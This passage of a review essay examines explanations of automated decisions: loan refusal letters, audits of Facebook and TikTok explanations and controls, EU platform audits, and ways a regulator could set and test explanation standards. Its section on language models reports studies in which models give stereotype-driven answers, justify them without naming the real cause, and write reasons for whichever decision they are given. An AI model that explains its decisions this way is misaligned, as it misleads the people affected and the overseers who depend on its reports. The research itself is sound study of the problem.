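The share of people stuck like this depends heavily on the model. With XGBoost, a more complex method, 53.1% of refused applicants in the same dataset had no way to get approval, although the model refused almost the same share of people overall. Across all three datasets and three kinds of model, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 53.1%. A bank that chooses a model for its accuracy may also be deciding, without noticing, whether the people it refuses can ever get approval.

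These results are probably optimistic for applicants, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. They counted doubling one's income as possible, for example. They also treated every feasible change as equally likely in their basic score, though they describe a version that accounts for difficulty.

They propose listing only the inputs that an applicant could change to get approved, most responsive first. When no change would work, they suggest that the bank could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. Notifying a regulator seems sensible, but withholding the reasons would be a mistake. An applicant who can't change the result has all the more reason to contest it, and to do that she needs to know what counted against her. It would be better for the bank to give her the reasons and tell her plainly that no change she could make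 would have led to approval.

### How much, in which direction and over what range

A letter can name the right input and still mislead an applicant about what to do with it, because American lenders need not say whether the input was too high or too low. Cheon and colleagues found that a higher income doesn't always help, though most people would guess that it does. SHAP listed monthly income as a reason in 48.1% of explanations from an XGBoost model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. For one applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, a change in income could have led to approval only if it was a decrease of at least 581.

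Another applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had been using less than 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting her use to 66% would have got her approved but cutting it to 55% would not. Fewer than 7% of the explanations named even one input that met three conditions: changing it alone would have changed the decision, any value past some threshold would have worked, and the change had to be in the direction people would expect. No explanation consisted entirely of such inputs.

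A bank could avoid much of this by using a model that never penalises a higher income. It could also give applicants a range instead of a single target. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, which found that people understand counterfactuals that describe a region of acceptable values more easily. For example, a letter could tell the applicant that any balance above $14,000 would be enough, as long as her income stayed between $45,000 and $60,000.

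It would take a longer study to find out whether ranges help more applicants succeed, because someone can understand a range without reaching it. Ranges can also reveal problems that a single target, such as using 50% of available credit, would hide. A letter that told an applicant to use either less than 50.4% of her credit or between 65.1% and 67.7% would look absurd, and she might reasonably ask the bank to justify it.

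### Does an explanation make a refusal seem fair?

An explanation could also harm an applicant by persuading her that an unjustified refusal was fair. In *Explaining models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how four styles of automatically generated explanation affected fairness judgements among more than 160 online workers. Participants considered some styles inherently less fair, while others increased their confidence that the algorithm was fair. Their judgements also depended on what they already thought about algorithms and about the use of particular inputs.

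A bank could therefore choose the style that made its decisions seem fairest. But fairness ratings have the same drawback as trust ratings, because an explanation that exposes bias should lower them. Dodge and colleagues found that different styles may better expose different problems, such as bias across the whole model or unfair treatment of particular cases.

Background knowledge can also affect how people judge a decision. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* reports a hiring experiment with 716 people, some of whom read about systemic injustice in past hiring decisions. The effect of this information depended on whether participants belonged to a historically advantaged group. An average fairness rating can hide such differences, and the people most likely to face discrimination may be a minority of those a bank surveys.

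None of this shows directly that explanations make people accept unjustified refusals, because participants were judging a system and had nothing to lose. The "Trust Junk" experiment makes it plausible, since the group with the fullest explanations went along with a discriminatory model more often. Someone who has just been refused a loan may be more suspicious than the participants were, but may also be more inclined to blame herself.

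A small, fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could have a system award or refuse participants bonuses for their work, with some refusals deliberately wrong. They could explain only half the refusals and let everyone appeal. If explanations reduced appeals against wrong refusals as much as appeals against correct ones, they would be calming people without informing them.

### What happens after real refusals

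There seems to be almost no published field evidence on whether refusal notices in credit, hiring or benefits lead to corrections, appeals or successful reapplications. Cheon and colleagues point out that American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused for over half a century, so the lack of evidence is surprising. Their own study tested the content of such reasons on historical data, and no applicant received the letters.

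A British case shows that affected people can expose errors on a large scale. In November 2025, Ustun shared a *Guardian* report on a trial in which the tax authority HMRC used travel data to look for families claiming child benefit after leaving the country. The trial wrongly suspected fraud in 46% of cases, and almost half of the flagged families still lived in the UK. According to the post he shared, the government stopped some families' benefits, then had to set up a hotline and spend months correcting the mistakes.

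These families knew they hadn't emigrated, so they could recognise the error from the accusation alone, without a feature attribution. Similarly, a refused borrower could recognise a wrong income figure if the bank showed it to her, but she probably couldn't tell if the figure had been badly weighted. The families' case doesn't show how much the wording of a notice matters, because everyone affected was in the same trial.

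Counting complaints wouldn't settle the question either. If few applicants complain about a bank's refusals, its decisions may be sound, or its letters may contain too little information to base a complaint on. A useful study would have to compare different letters and separately determine which refusals were wrong.

A large lender could do this by randomly sending refused applicants one of two letters that both meet the legal requirements. One would give its usual list of reasons, and the other would add the data used, the changes (with ranges) that would have led to approval, and how to ask for a review. Independent reviewers, who didn't know which letter each person had received, would re-examine a random sample of the refusals. Researchers would then follow all consenting applicants for a year or two and record corrections, requests for review, overturned decisions and new applications,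 including those to other lenders.

The most informative result would be the share of wrongly refused applicants who contest the decision minus the share of correctly refused applicants who do, because a letter that merely encouraged everyone to complain would raise both shares. To measure recourse, the researchers would count how many people later got a loan they could repay, since a letter that led people into unaffordable debt would not have helped them.

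Such a study would need to be big. Suppose 5% of people who get the usual letter obtain a loan within a year, and the new letter raises this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the lender would need a little over 8,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of wrongly refused people who contest would take about 200 such people per group, and if 5% of refusals were wrong, reviewers would have to re-examine about 4,000 refusals in each group to find them. That would be expensive, though probably not for a large bank.

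The researchers should also report the results separately for different groups of applicants. A new letter could raise the average success rate by helping confident, well-educated applicants while doing nothing for people who find official letters hard to read. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveyed over 300 publications and found no metric for whether all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them.

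## Audits of explanations in deployed systems

An applicant turned down by a bank can rarely check the reasons in the refusal letter, because she doesn't know how the bank's system processed her data. An auditor who controls a system's inputs can compare the explanation shown to a user with what the system did. Researchers have run such audits mainly on social media, where anyone can buy an advert or open an account.

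### Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?"

In 2014 Facebook added a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" to its adverts. In a typical explanation, Facebook told the user that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, and that there "may be other reasons", such as the user's age or location.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues checked Facebook's advert explanations by buying adverts themselves. Because they had set the targeting, they knew what a full and true explanation would contain. They recruited 35 people, mainly through colleagues and family, to install a browser extension that recorded the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanations. They then targeted these volunteers with adverts for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, usually bidding about three times the price Facebook suggested. Of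 their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which gave them 254 explanations from 14 people.

They tested five properties.

| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Explanations reflect the criteria each user met | Yes |
| Consistency | Users who met the same criteria get the same explanation | No failures found |
| Determinism | A user always gets the same explanation for the same targeting | Not always: 3% of adverts that someone saw repeatedly had more than one |
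| Completeness | The explanation lists every criterion that applied to the user | No |
| Correctness | The advertiser used every criterion listed | Not always |

In 79 campaigns, Andreou and colleagues targeted people who met two or three criteria. Facebook never named more than one criterion in its explanations. When the criteria were of the same type, it named the most common one in all 52 explanations collected. For example, if an advert targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook mentioned only video games. Naming the rarer interest would have better explained to the user why she in particular saw the advert. An advertiser could also exploit this rule to hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that almost everyone meets, though the researchers didn't show that any advertiser had done so.

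When an advertiser combined different types of targeting criteria, Facebook named demographics before interests, and interests before behaviour, although people often consider behaviour more sensitive than demographics. It never mentioned criteria the advertiser used to exclude people. If the information came from a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data), Facebook named the broker but not the information. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made targeting criteria in the US, including income level.

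Facebook also suggested reasons that no advertiser had chosen. In 65 campaigns, the researchers set no location, yet in every explanation Facebook told the user that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a certain place, which was always where the user was at the time. Because Facebook wrote only that this "may" be a reason, Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect. They don't think Facebook meant to mislead anyone, and suspect that its software filled in the user's location when the advertiser hadn't set one.

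A separate page listed the interests that Facebook had inferred about each user, but 97% of its explanations were too vague to help someone stop Facebook from drawing the same conclusion again. For instance, Facebook told people that they had liked a page related to an interest, but not which page. In a small test with a new account, the researchers found nothing false in these explanations.

A sample of fourteen people is too small to show how common each fault was, but a single counterexample proves that the explanations were not always complete.

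European law now requires platforms to disclose the main parameters used to target an advert, but it is unclear how specific they must be. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) raises the question of whether a platform that shows an advert to men under 30 must tell them so, or only that it used their gender and age. Under either reading, a platform that used three criteria probably could not disclose only one.

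### When AI chooses the audience

Advertisers now have less say in who sees their ads. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. It also introduced Advantage+, which uses AI to find an audience without detailed criteria from the advertiser. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested whether Meta's ad explanations and controls still worked.

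Researchers collected 3,868 adverts from 201 Facebook users over three rounds, about a week apart. Some participants, chosen at random, told Facebook that they wanted to "See less" of either parenting or body weight control. Both topics can be painful, and some women have described how adverts about pregnancy and children forced them to revisit trauma. Meta promised that people who used the control would see fewer adverts on the topic.

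The table shows the average share of adverts on the topic, with loosely related ones counted as half.

| Topic and group | Before | A week after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no request | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, no request | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The change did not differ significantly between the groups for either topic, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, which seems too strong. On both topics, people who used the control fared better than those who didn't, by 8.5 and 5.6 percentage points. The study recorded at most 22 adverts per person, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The increase for body weight is also partly artificial, because the researchers asked participants who had seen no related adverts to visit the websites of companies such as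 WeightWatchers. Still, someone who asked to see less about parenting is unlikely to be satisfied with a drop from 16.3% to 13.9%.

The control may also work worst for the people Meta has most reason to target. Among participants who asked for fewer parenting adverts, the share of those adverts rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. After correction for multiple tests, this difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

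For adverts that made sense only in one area, such as those for local events or property, 67% of explanations gave nothing more specific than age, gender, language or a location in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's Advantage+ is the reason, but they couldn't see which adverts had used it. They also seem to have classified only the part of each explanation about the advertiser's choices. Since 2023, Meta's explanations have also had a part about the user's own activity, which may have told people more.

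These generic explanations could well be true. If an advertiser asks only for American adults and lets Meta's AI choose among them, "American adults" accurately describes the advertiser's choices but doesn't explain why the AI picked this particular user. Andreou and colleagues' method would not reveal this omission, because a researcher who bought such an advert would find that the explanation matched her instructions.

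### False reasons and working buttons on TikTok

An explanation is easiest to disprove when it refers to something the user never did. For *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts on TikTok and recorded the reasons the app gave for recommending videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. It stated this as fact, whereas Facebook's explanations included the word "may". TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which may be true but contain no information about the user.

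Auditors can test controls in a similar way. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, made copies of TikTok accounts with identical viewing histories, so that any later difference could come only from what the accounts did next or from chance. In one test, all the copies had a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching these videos and 16% for those that began skipping them. Accounts that watched the cooking videos and then marked each one "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was not significantly more than accounts with no interest in cooking received.

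This button works, although TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people may never find it. In 10 of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping, and in the other five it made no significant difference.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop rejecting the videos and watch them again. Among accounts that had previously only skipped them, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five betting runs. It came back less often among accounts that had used "Not Interested". It isn't obvious that TikTok did anything wrong, since watching cooking videos to the end is a good reason for the algorithm to show more of them. But someone trying to give up gambling might want the button to keep working even if she gives in and watches betting videos again, and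 nothing on the button indicates whether it will.

### What paid auditors checked

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year by a firm they choose and pay. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the public versions of four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

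Platforms must let users change how a recommender system ranks content, and their auditors checked this in different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an influence, but didn't report how large it was. Meta's auditors confirmed, in nearly identical words for Facebook and Instagram, that the option existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors wrote that they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked throughout the period, because they couldn't assess every change to the system.

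TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. TikTok's results may therefore be worse partly because its auditors were more candid.

The auditors did not establish several things a user would want to know: how much the options change a feed, whether the change lasts, and whether people understand the choice. Solarova and colleagues did not compare how auditors checked the platforms' descriptions of their ranking criteria, which are the explanations the Act requires. They cite earlier work that found nobody had defined terms such as "plain and intelligible language", so platforms and auditors each made up their own benchmarks. They also warn that an auditor who uses a platform's explanations as evidence may be relying on false ones, and give TikTok's remark about comments as an example.

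Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, like those run on TikTok, which would catch things that a review of documents can't. But they concede that such tests are hard to replicate and that simulated users don't behave much like real ones. The results can also go out of date quickly. Some of the explanatory features that Mousavi and colleagues had audited were gone by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

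### Statements of reasons

Online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must submit a copy of their statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks whether a reader could understand and challenge a decision from such a record alone. He lists ten questions that a record should answer, and finds that the database's format covers four in full, two in part and four not at all. The four it omits are why the matter was open to dispute, what the decision's validity depends on, whether someone could work through the decision again, and how to challenge it.

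Platforms can add free text, so Brandes also looked at 25 real statements, each from a different platform. Only two addressed any of the four missing questions. In 18, no free text explained why the post or account broke the rule, and on a stricter reading this was true of 24.

That last finding is the most serious, because the Act requires platforms to explain exactly this. But the sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding, which only Brandes checked. The database copy may also contain less than the user received, so the lack of a complaint route there doesn't show that platforms failed to tell users about one.

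No check of the database could show that the reasons are true. Brandes tested automatic checks on invented records and found that a false record passes all of them. To catch one, an auditor would need the post, the rule and evidence of how the platform applied the rule.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Anyone with access to a language model can submit thousands of questions that differ in a single detail. If the detail changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

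*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reviews the early tests of this kind. Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave answers driven by a stereotype, then justified them step by step without mentioning the feature that had triggered it. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The dependence varied with the task and model size, and was often weaker in larger models.

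The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues shows that a 2025 model still had this problem. Some cases where the model left out the applicant's religion may not be real omissions, because a language model can answer the same question differently by chance. Auditors can separate real omissions from chance variation by submitting each application several times and counting only the differences that persist.

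Even a careful test covers only the factors that someone thought to vary. If a model penalises applicants for spelling mistakes and nobody changes the spelling, its explanations will pass even if they never mention spelling. The result also applies only to the version tested, and providers replace their models often.

Veldanda's own experiment concerns a different failure, in which a model explains the same decision better to some people than to others. He wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, and gave each to five models in two versions that differed only in the person's name or a similar sign of their group. The prompt included the decision, so the model only had to explain it. A bank might use a language model in the same way, to write letters explaining decisions that another system made.

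Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight of his measures, including length, tone and reading level. But this result means little, because he tested the size of the difference within each pair and ignored its direction. Two texts about the same decision will nearly always differ in length, and his test counts any such difference as a disparity. A fair comparison would also need pairs of names from the same group, to show how much the texts vary when the group stays the same.

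The analysis that takes direction into account is more informative, but its results are much weaker. Only 4 of 25 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations about women were on average 17 words longer than those about men and gave more separate reasons. Explanations about Muslims gave 1.6 fewer reasons than those about Christians and were slightly harder to read, but that comparison used only eight scenarios. These results justify a larger study, but they don't show that models generally give minorities worse explanations of decisions.

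Differences between models were larger. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Veldanda limited the length of each response and deleted Qwen's preliminary reasoning before measuring the rest. If that reasoning counted towards the limit, the limit may have cut some of the short explanations off.

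He also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, and got a response every time except for four technical failures. A model that can write reasons for both refusing and approving the same applicant is drawing on her file and the stated outcome, not on knowledge of how the decision was made. If a bank used such a model to write its decision letters without giving it the real factors, the letters would state the real reasons only by chance.

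### What audits can't show about readers

An auditor who knows a system's inputs can prove that its explanation is false, as on TikTok, or incomplete, as on Facebook. Auditing a bank this way would be harder, because sending it invented loan applications could count as fraud. Outsiders would probably need the bank's cooperation or a regulator's powers.

Audits do not measure how an explanation affects its readers. Andreou and colleagues showed that Facebook's ad explanations named locations that advertisers had not chosen. They did not test whether users believed these explanations or acted on them, and left such questions to later studies. Answering them requires experiments on people, like those on deceptive explanations described in earlier sections.

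Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested controls that do nothing useful in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. In their main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that only shuffled them. The rest had either no control or a button that swapped the first two threads.

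An earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues found almost no effect. The biggest gap between any two of their groups was about 0.13 points, and it involved the working slider. They suspect that the earlier increase partly reflected a real benefit, because participants saw only ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones.

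Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. Because people chose whether to use the slider, part of this may reflect existing differences between those who did and those who didn't. In the main experiment, having a slider on the screen did not make people noticeably happier.

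This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a platform can't win much goodwill with a fake control. But Hsu and colleagues measured enjoyment and feelings of control, not whether people believed they were seeing the most popular posts. Someone who presses "See less" and wrongly believes it worked may stop looking for another way to avoid the adverts, even if she is no more satisfied than before. The sliders also changed the feed at once, whereas "See less" is supposed to change it later, so it is much harder for her to notice that nothing has happened.

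## How a standard could be written and tested

A regulator that wants better refusal letters could write its standard in at least six ways. It could prescribe what a letter contains, how the bank works out the reasons, or what the letter looks like. It could also restrict banks to models that people can follow, require proof that readers understand the letters, or send in independent auditors. Each approach prevents some ways of misleading applicants but not others.

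### Prescribing the content

Most current laws regulate content. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to write a better content rule. Each week for seven weeks, a sociology student drafted a policy and a computer science student tried to comply with it, both with help from academic advisers. The computer science student often also tried to meet the policy with a deliberately bad explanation. Once, she built a biased model for predicting sepsis and explained that it gave age a lot of weight for people over 50, who get sepsis more often, and little for anyone younger. Her colleagues sensed that something was wrong, and their questions uncovered the bias. Regulators could copy this exercise cheaply by paying someone to find the worst explanation that a draft rule allows.

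Even a detailed list of requirements may achieve little. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students, most with some professional or research experience, to explain a system that screens eye images for damage caused by diabetes. In a first experiment, some students received a one-sentence policy and others also received a list of required content, but the list made little difference. In a second, 70 students were graded on following the list. They met more of the requirements, but only 20% stated which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

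The explanations remained hard to understand. The researchers judged that 88% of the students' solutions would probably make no sense to readers without machine learning expertise. One student just printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels. Only four of the explanations written for individual cases met the required eighth-grade reading level. No patients or nurses took part, so the 88% is the researchers' own estimate. A professional team would also have easier access to medical advice. Still, if a bank gives its engineers a checklist, the letters they produce will probably be similarly hard to understand.

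A content rule prevents a bank from leaving out a required item, but the bank can still choose the most convenient of several true reasons or word it so that nobody understands. Such a rule is easy to write, though every added item makes the letter longer.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards with an unusual content rule, under which the bank must also state what the reader can't conclude. Their published loan card is for the German credit applicant mentioned earlier, whom a decision tree refused for having no savings. The card begins with the change needed to reverse the decision, which is opening a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks (about €51).

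The card then gives the conditions under which this advice stays valid. The applicant must keep more than 100 marks in savings and not open a checking account, but her housing and any other loans make no difference. It also warns that changes in other inputs, such as her job or the number of people she supports, could lead to another refusal. The card ends by describing similar applicants, those under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, who get the same refusal and advice.

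An applicant learns much more from this than from the savings target alone. But the warning about other inputs gives only examples, so she can't tell which other changes are safe. The age limit appears only in the description of similar applicants, so she may not realise that the advice could change when she gets older. Since the advice holds only while the bank keeps the same model, a standard could require the bank to honour the card for a fixed period, such as a year.

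Günther and colleagues' card for doctors is more technical and adds two dotted lines to a chart of SHAP values for age, marking how much the prediction could change if a patient's age changed. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the chart to guess what the model would predict for an older patient. Banks and hospitals could produce both kinds of card automatically from templates, but someone has to design a new template for each explanation method and use. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users.

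### Fixing the method and its settings

A bank that can switch between explanation methods can pick the reasons that suit it. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation and to give the people affected a say. Since agreement will take time, they would first require providers to disclose their method and settings. They admit that disclosure would still allow some manipulation, but think it would make constant switching harder.

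The settings would mean little to an applicant, but an auditor could use them to repeat the calculation and check that it produces the reasons in the letter. The bank would have to record everything that affects the result, including the reference group, the inputs that may appear in a counterfactual and any random starting point. It should also fix these settings before it sees the applications, as researchers register an analysis plan before they collect data.

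A bank could still choose settings that favour it across all its applicants. If the regulator chose the settings, the bank could still choose its model, and the prescribed method might work poorly for that model. There is no single correct reference group, so the regulator would have to pick one based on its usefulness to applicants. The main drawback is that banks couldn't adopt a better method until the regulator revised the standard.

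### Prescribing the format

Rules about length and layout are easy to write and enforce, but they can backfire. One draft in the policy-writing study by Nahar and colleagues limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type. The engineering side couldn't fit enough information into that space. After the team dropped the limit, the explanations became longer but easier to understand.

A legally prescribed form can also remain hard to understand for years. American Banker's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren't enough* describes a study in which more than 650 consumers were shown the credit card disclosures that US law requires, and many couldn't understand them.

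Testing a form before adopting it can make a big difference. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replaced the forms that American mortgage borrowers receive, it had prototypes tested in ten rounds of interviews. It then commissioned an experiment, reported in Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013). In 20 places across the US, 858 people used either the old or the new forms to answer questions about loans. The analysis covered 39 questions, such as whether the interest rate could rise.

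| Task | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understand one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Compare an offer with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| All 39 questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |

The overall gain of 16.9 points is large compared with the margin of error, which was at most about 4.7 points with about 430 readers per version. People with and without recent mortgage experience gained about equally. But readers of the new forms still got almost a quarter of the questions wrong, even in a quiet room with no salesperson present.

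The work took almost three years. According to the testers' account, published by the Society for Technical Communication, the interviews began in January 2011 and the experiment ended in August 2013, with further interviews for special versions. Explanations of AI decisions would be harder to standardise, because the reasons differ from one applicant to the next. The CFPB's *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers* points out that a shorter form is no improvement if it confuses people more.

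A prescribed format prevents a bank from burying the important facts, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation contains the right facts or a useful reason.

### Requiring interpretable models

A bank that uses a simple points table doesn't need a separate method to explain its decisions. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that policy should distinguish models that people can interpret directly from models that need post-hoc explanations, especially when the stakes are high. They run PolyML, a company with its own technique for building explainable models, so they could profit from such a policy. But Goethals and colleagues, who are academics, also think interpretable models deserve more attention in high-stakes decisions.

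Such a requirement would stop the bank from choosing among post-hoc explanations. But the bank could still decide which parts of the points table to mention in its letter, and a points table can penalise applicants for their postcode as easily as a complex model can.

Simple models may make less accurate decisions, though researchers disagree about how often they do. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that complex models can help lenders assess people with short credit histories. If disclosure duties are unpredictable, lenders may switch to simpler models and refuse more of these people.

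Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. They find that allowing only fully transparent models is inefficient as long as the bias from conflicting aims is small compared with the uncertainty about the true state of the world. In credit, this means roughly that a regulator should let a lender use a less transparent model that captures more information if their aims are similar. The result is a weaker argument against banning such models when their aims differ a lot, and the dispute over refusal letters is largely about how much they differ.

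### Requiring a measured effect

Lauren Willis, a law professor, thinks companies can easily get around rules on disclosure and design. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, she proposes that the law instead set a level of understanding that customers must reach and let each firm decide how to get them there. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension* quotes her warning that disclosures which do well in experiments can still fail once the studies end and the marketing begins. She would therefore test firms' actual customers.

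One precedent is environmental law, which can limit a factory's emissions without dictating which equipment it installs, as Willis explains in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). Another is the American rule that a drug company wanting to sell a medicine over the counter must first release it in a limited number of shops and show that buyers understood the directions. Willis suggests starting with firms that have deceived customers, by making comprehension targets part of any settlement.

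The sanctions would need some adapting. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, lists several from her work, including refusing to enforce a contract term that customers systematically misunderstand. That wouldn't help a refused applicant, who has no contract, but a regulator could make the bank rewrite its letters and offer to reconsider recent applications.

The British communications regulator Ofcom has considered a milder version. *AI Explainability* (Bustani, 2020), a presentation by Ofcom's international director, suggests requiring periodic comprehension tests of disclosure methods. The slides also report that bullet points with icons raised people's understanding of online terms and conditions by up to 36%. People still answered only 40–50% of the questions correctly, so one round of improvements may not be enough.

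A measured standard can catch misleading wording that no rule-writer foresaw. But a bank can prepare for the test, and a false explanation might pass it. The standard also requires repeated testing, which costs money.

### Relying on independent audit

Bauer and colleagues want independent, accredited intermediaries to explain lenders' models, and suggest two kinds of report. One would show an applicant which factors counted in her case, which realistic changes could help, and how uncertain the explanation is. The other would show supervisors how the whole model behaves, including whether its explanations are stable and whether it disadvantages particular groups. The intermediary would work in a secure data vault, so the lender wouldn't have to publish its model.

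An auditor with this access could catch false reasons and hidden proxies for race, but may have incentives to overlook them. Bauer and colleagues would bar a firm from both advising a lender on its model and certifying the explanations, and would closely monitor any firm that depends on a few large clients. They still warn that certification can become a mere licence if the testing standards are weak. In the first audits under the Digital Services Act, auditors had to invent some of their own benchmarks, which suggests this could easily happen. Accreditation and secure access also cost money. Even an accurate report can confuse the applicant who receives it.

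| What the standard fixes | Advocates | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Günther and colleagues, for cards | Leaving out a required item | Convenient reasons, obscure wording | Longer letters |
| Method and settings | Goethals and colleagues | Switching methods between applicants | Choice of model | Slow adoption of better methods |
| Format | CFPB, after testing | Burying important facts | Useless reasons in a clear layout | Years of design and testing |
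| Interpretable models | Witzel and colleagues | Choosing among post-hoc explanations | Selective letters, proxies | Possibly worse decisions |
| Measured effect | Willis | Wording that leaves readers uninformed | Preparing for the test, false but helpful explanations | Repeated tests |
| Independent audit | Bauer and colleagues | False reasons, hidden proxies | Dependent auditors, confused readers | Accreditation and secure access |

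No single approach checks both what the system did and what the reader learned, so a sensible standard would probably combine several: a short list of required content, settings the bank fixes in advance, an auditor's check that the letters match what the system did, and a test of what readers learn from them. It could leave the format largely to the bank.

### Lessons from informed consent

Doctors have long had to explain complicated matters to patients who know much less than they do. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues compare AI explanations with informed consent, in which a doctor explains the risks and benefits of a treatment before the patient agrees to it. The argument rests on analogy rather than experiment, but doctors have decades of experience with how such explanations go wrong.

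Menon and colleagues think patients benefit when doctors don't tell them everything. A good doctor selects what a particular patient needs to make a decision or ask a question. An explanation of an AI decision can also be selective without being flawed, so a standard should state what explanations are for. A regulator could then judge whether a bank selected the right information. Menon and colleagues also recommend requiring more detail when the risk is higher and updating the rules regularly.

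Written consent forms are less encouraging. Everyone on the research team had filled out a long one at the dentist without reading it. Hospitals can use such forms mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Patients often still learn what they need because the doctor also talks to them, and doctors who neglect this can lose the respect of their colleagues. AI developers have no comparable professional norm, and a refused applicant may never speak to anyone who knows why the system refused her. Menon and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for evidence that users understand the explanations. Giving applicants a named person to call would also help.

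They also argue that explaining a decision shows respect for the person, whatever else it achieves. That is a good reason to send a letter, but it doesn't help a regulator judge it, since a letter that only appears to explain the decision can be just as polite.

### A worked test for refusal letters

Suppose a regulator wants to test a bank's refusal letters on members of the public. An auditor first checks that the explanations match the system, because a false explanation could also help people score well on the test. The testers then randomly assign participants to receive a bare refusal, the bank's explanation, or a placebic explanation, which is about as long as the bank's but gives no real information. The placebic group shows whether people learn from the content or merely respond to a longer, more official letter.

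Each participant reads two cases. In the first, the participant sees a refused application and the letter, then chooses which of two changes would have led to approval. The testers know the answer because they have run both changes through the bank's system. They should mostly ask about changes that the letter doesn't mention. If the letter gives a savings target of £14,000, participants can tell whether £14,000 would be enough just by reading the letter.

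The second case tests whether people notice errors. Participants play the applicant and receive a sheet with their true circumstances. For half of them, the testers give the bank's system one wrong fact, such as an income of £24,000 instead of £42,000, and the system uses it to produce the decision and letter. All participants say whether they would ask the bank to check its records. The score is the share who ask when there is an error minus the share who ask when there isn't, so a letter can't score well by making everyone suspicious.

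For the first case, suppose 60% of people choose correctly without a useful explanation and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 70%. The number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.1 is the size of the rise. The result is about 350 people per group.

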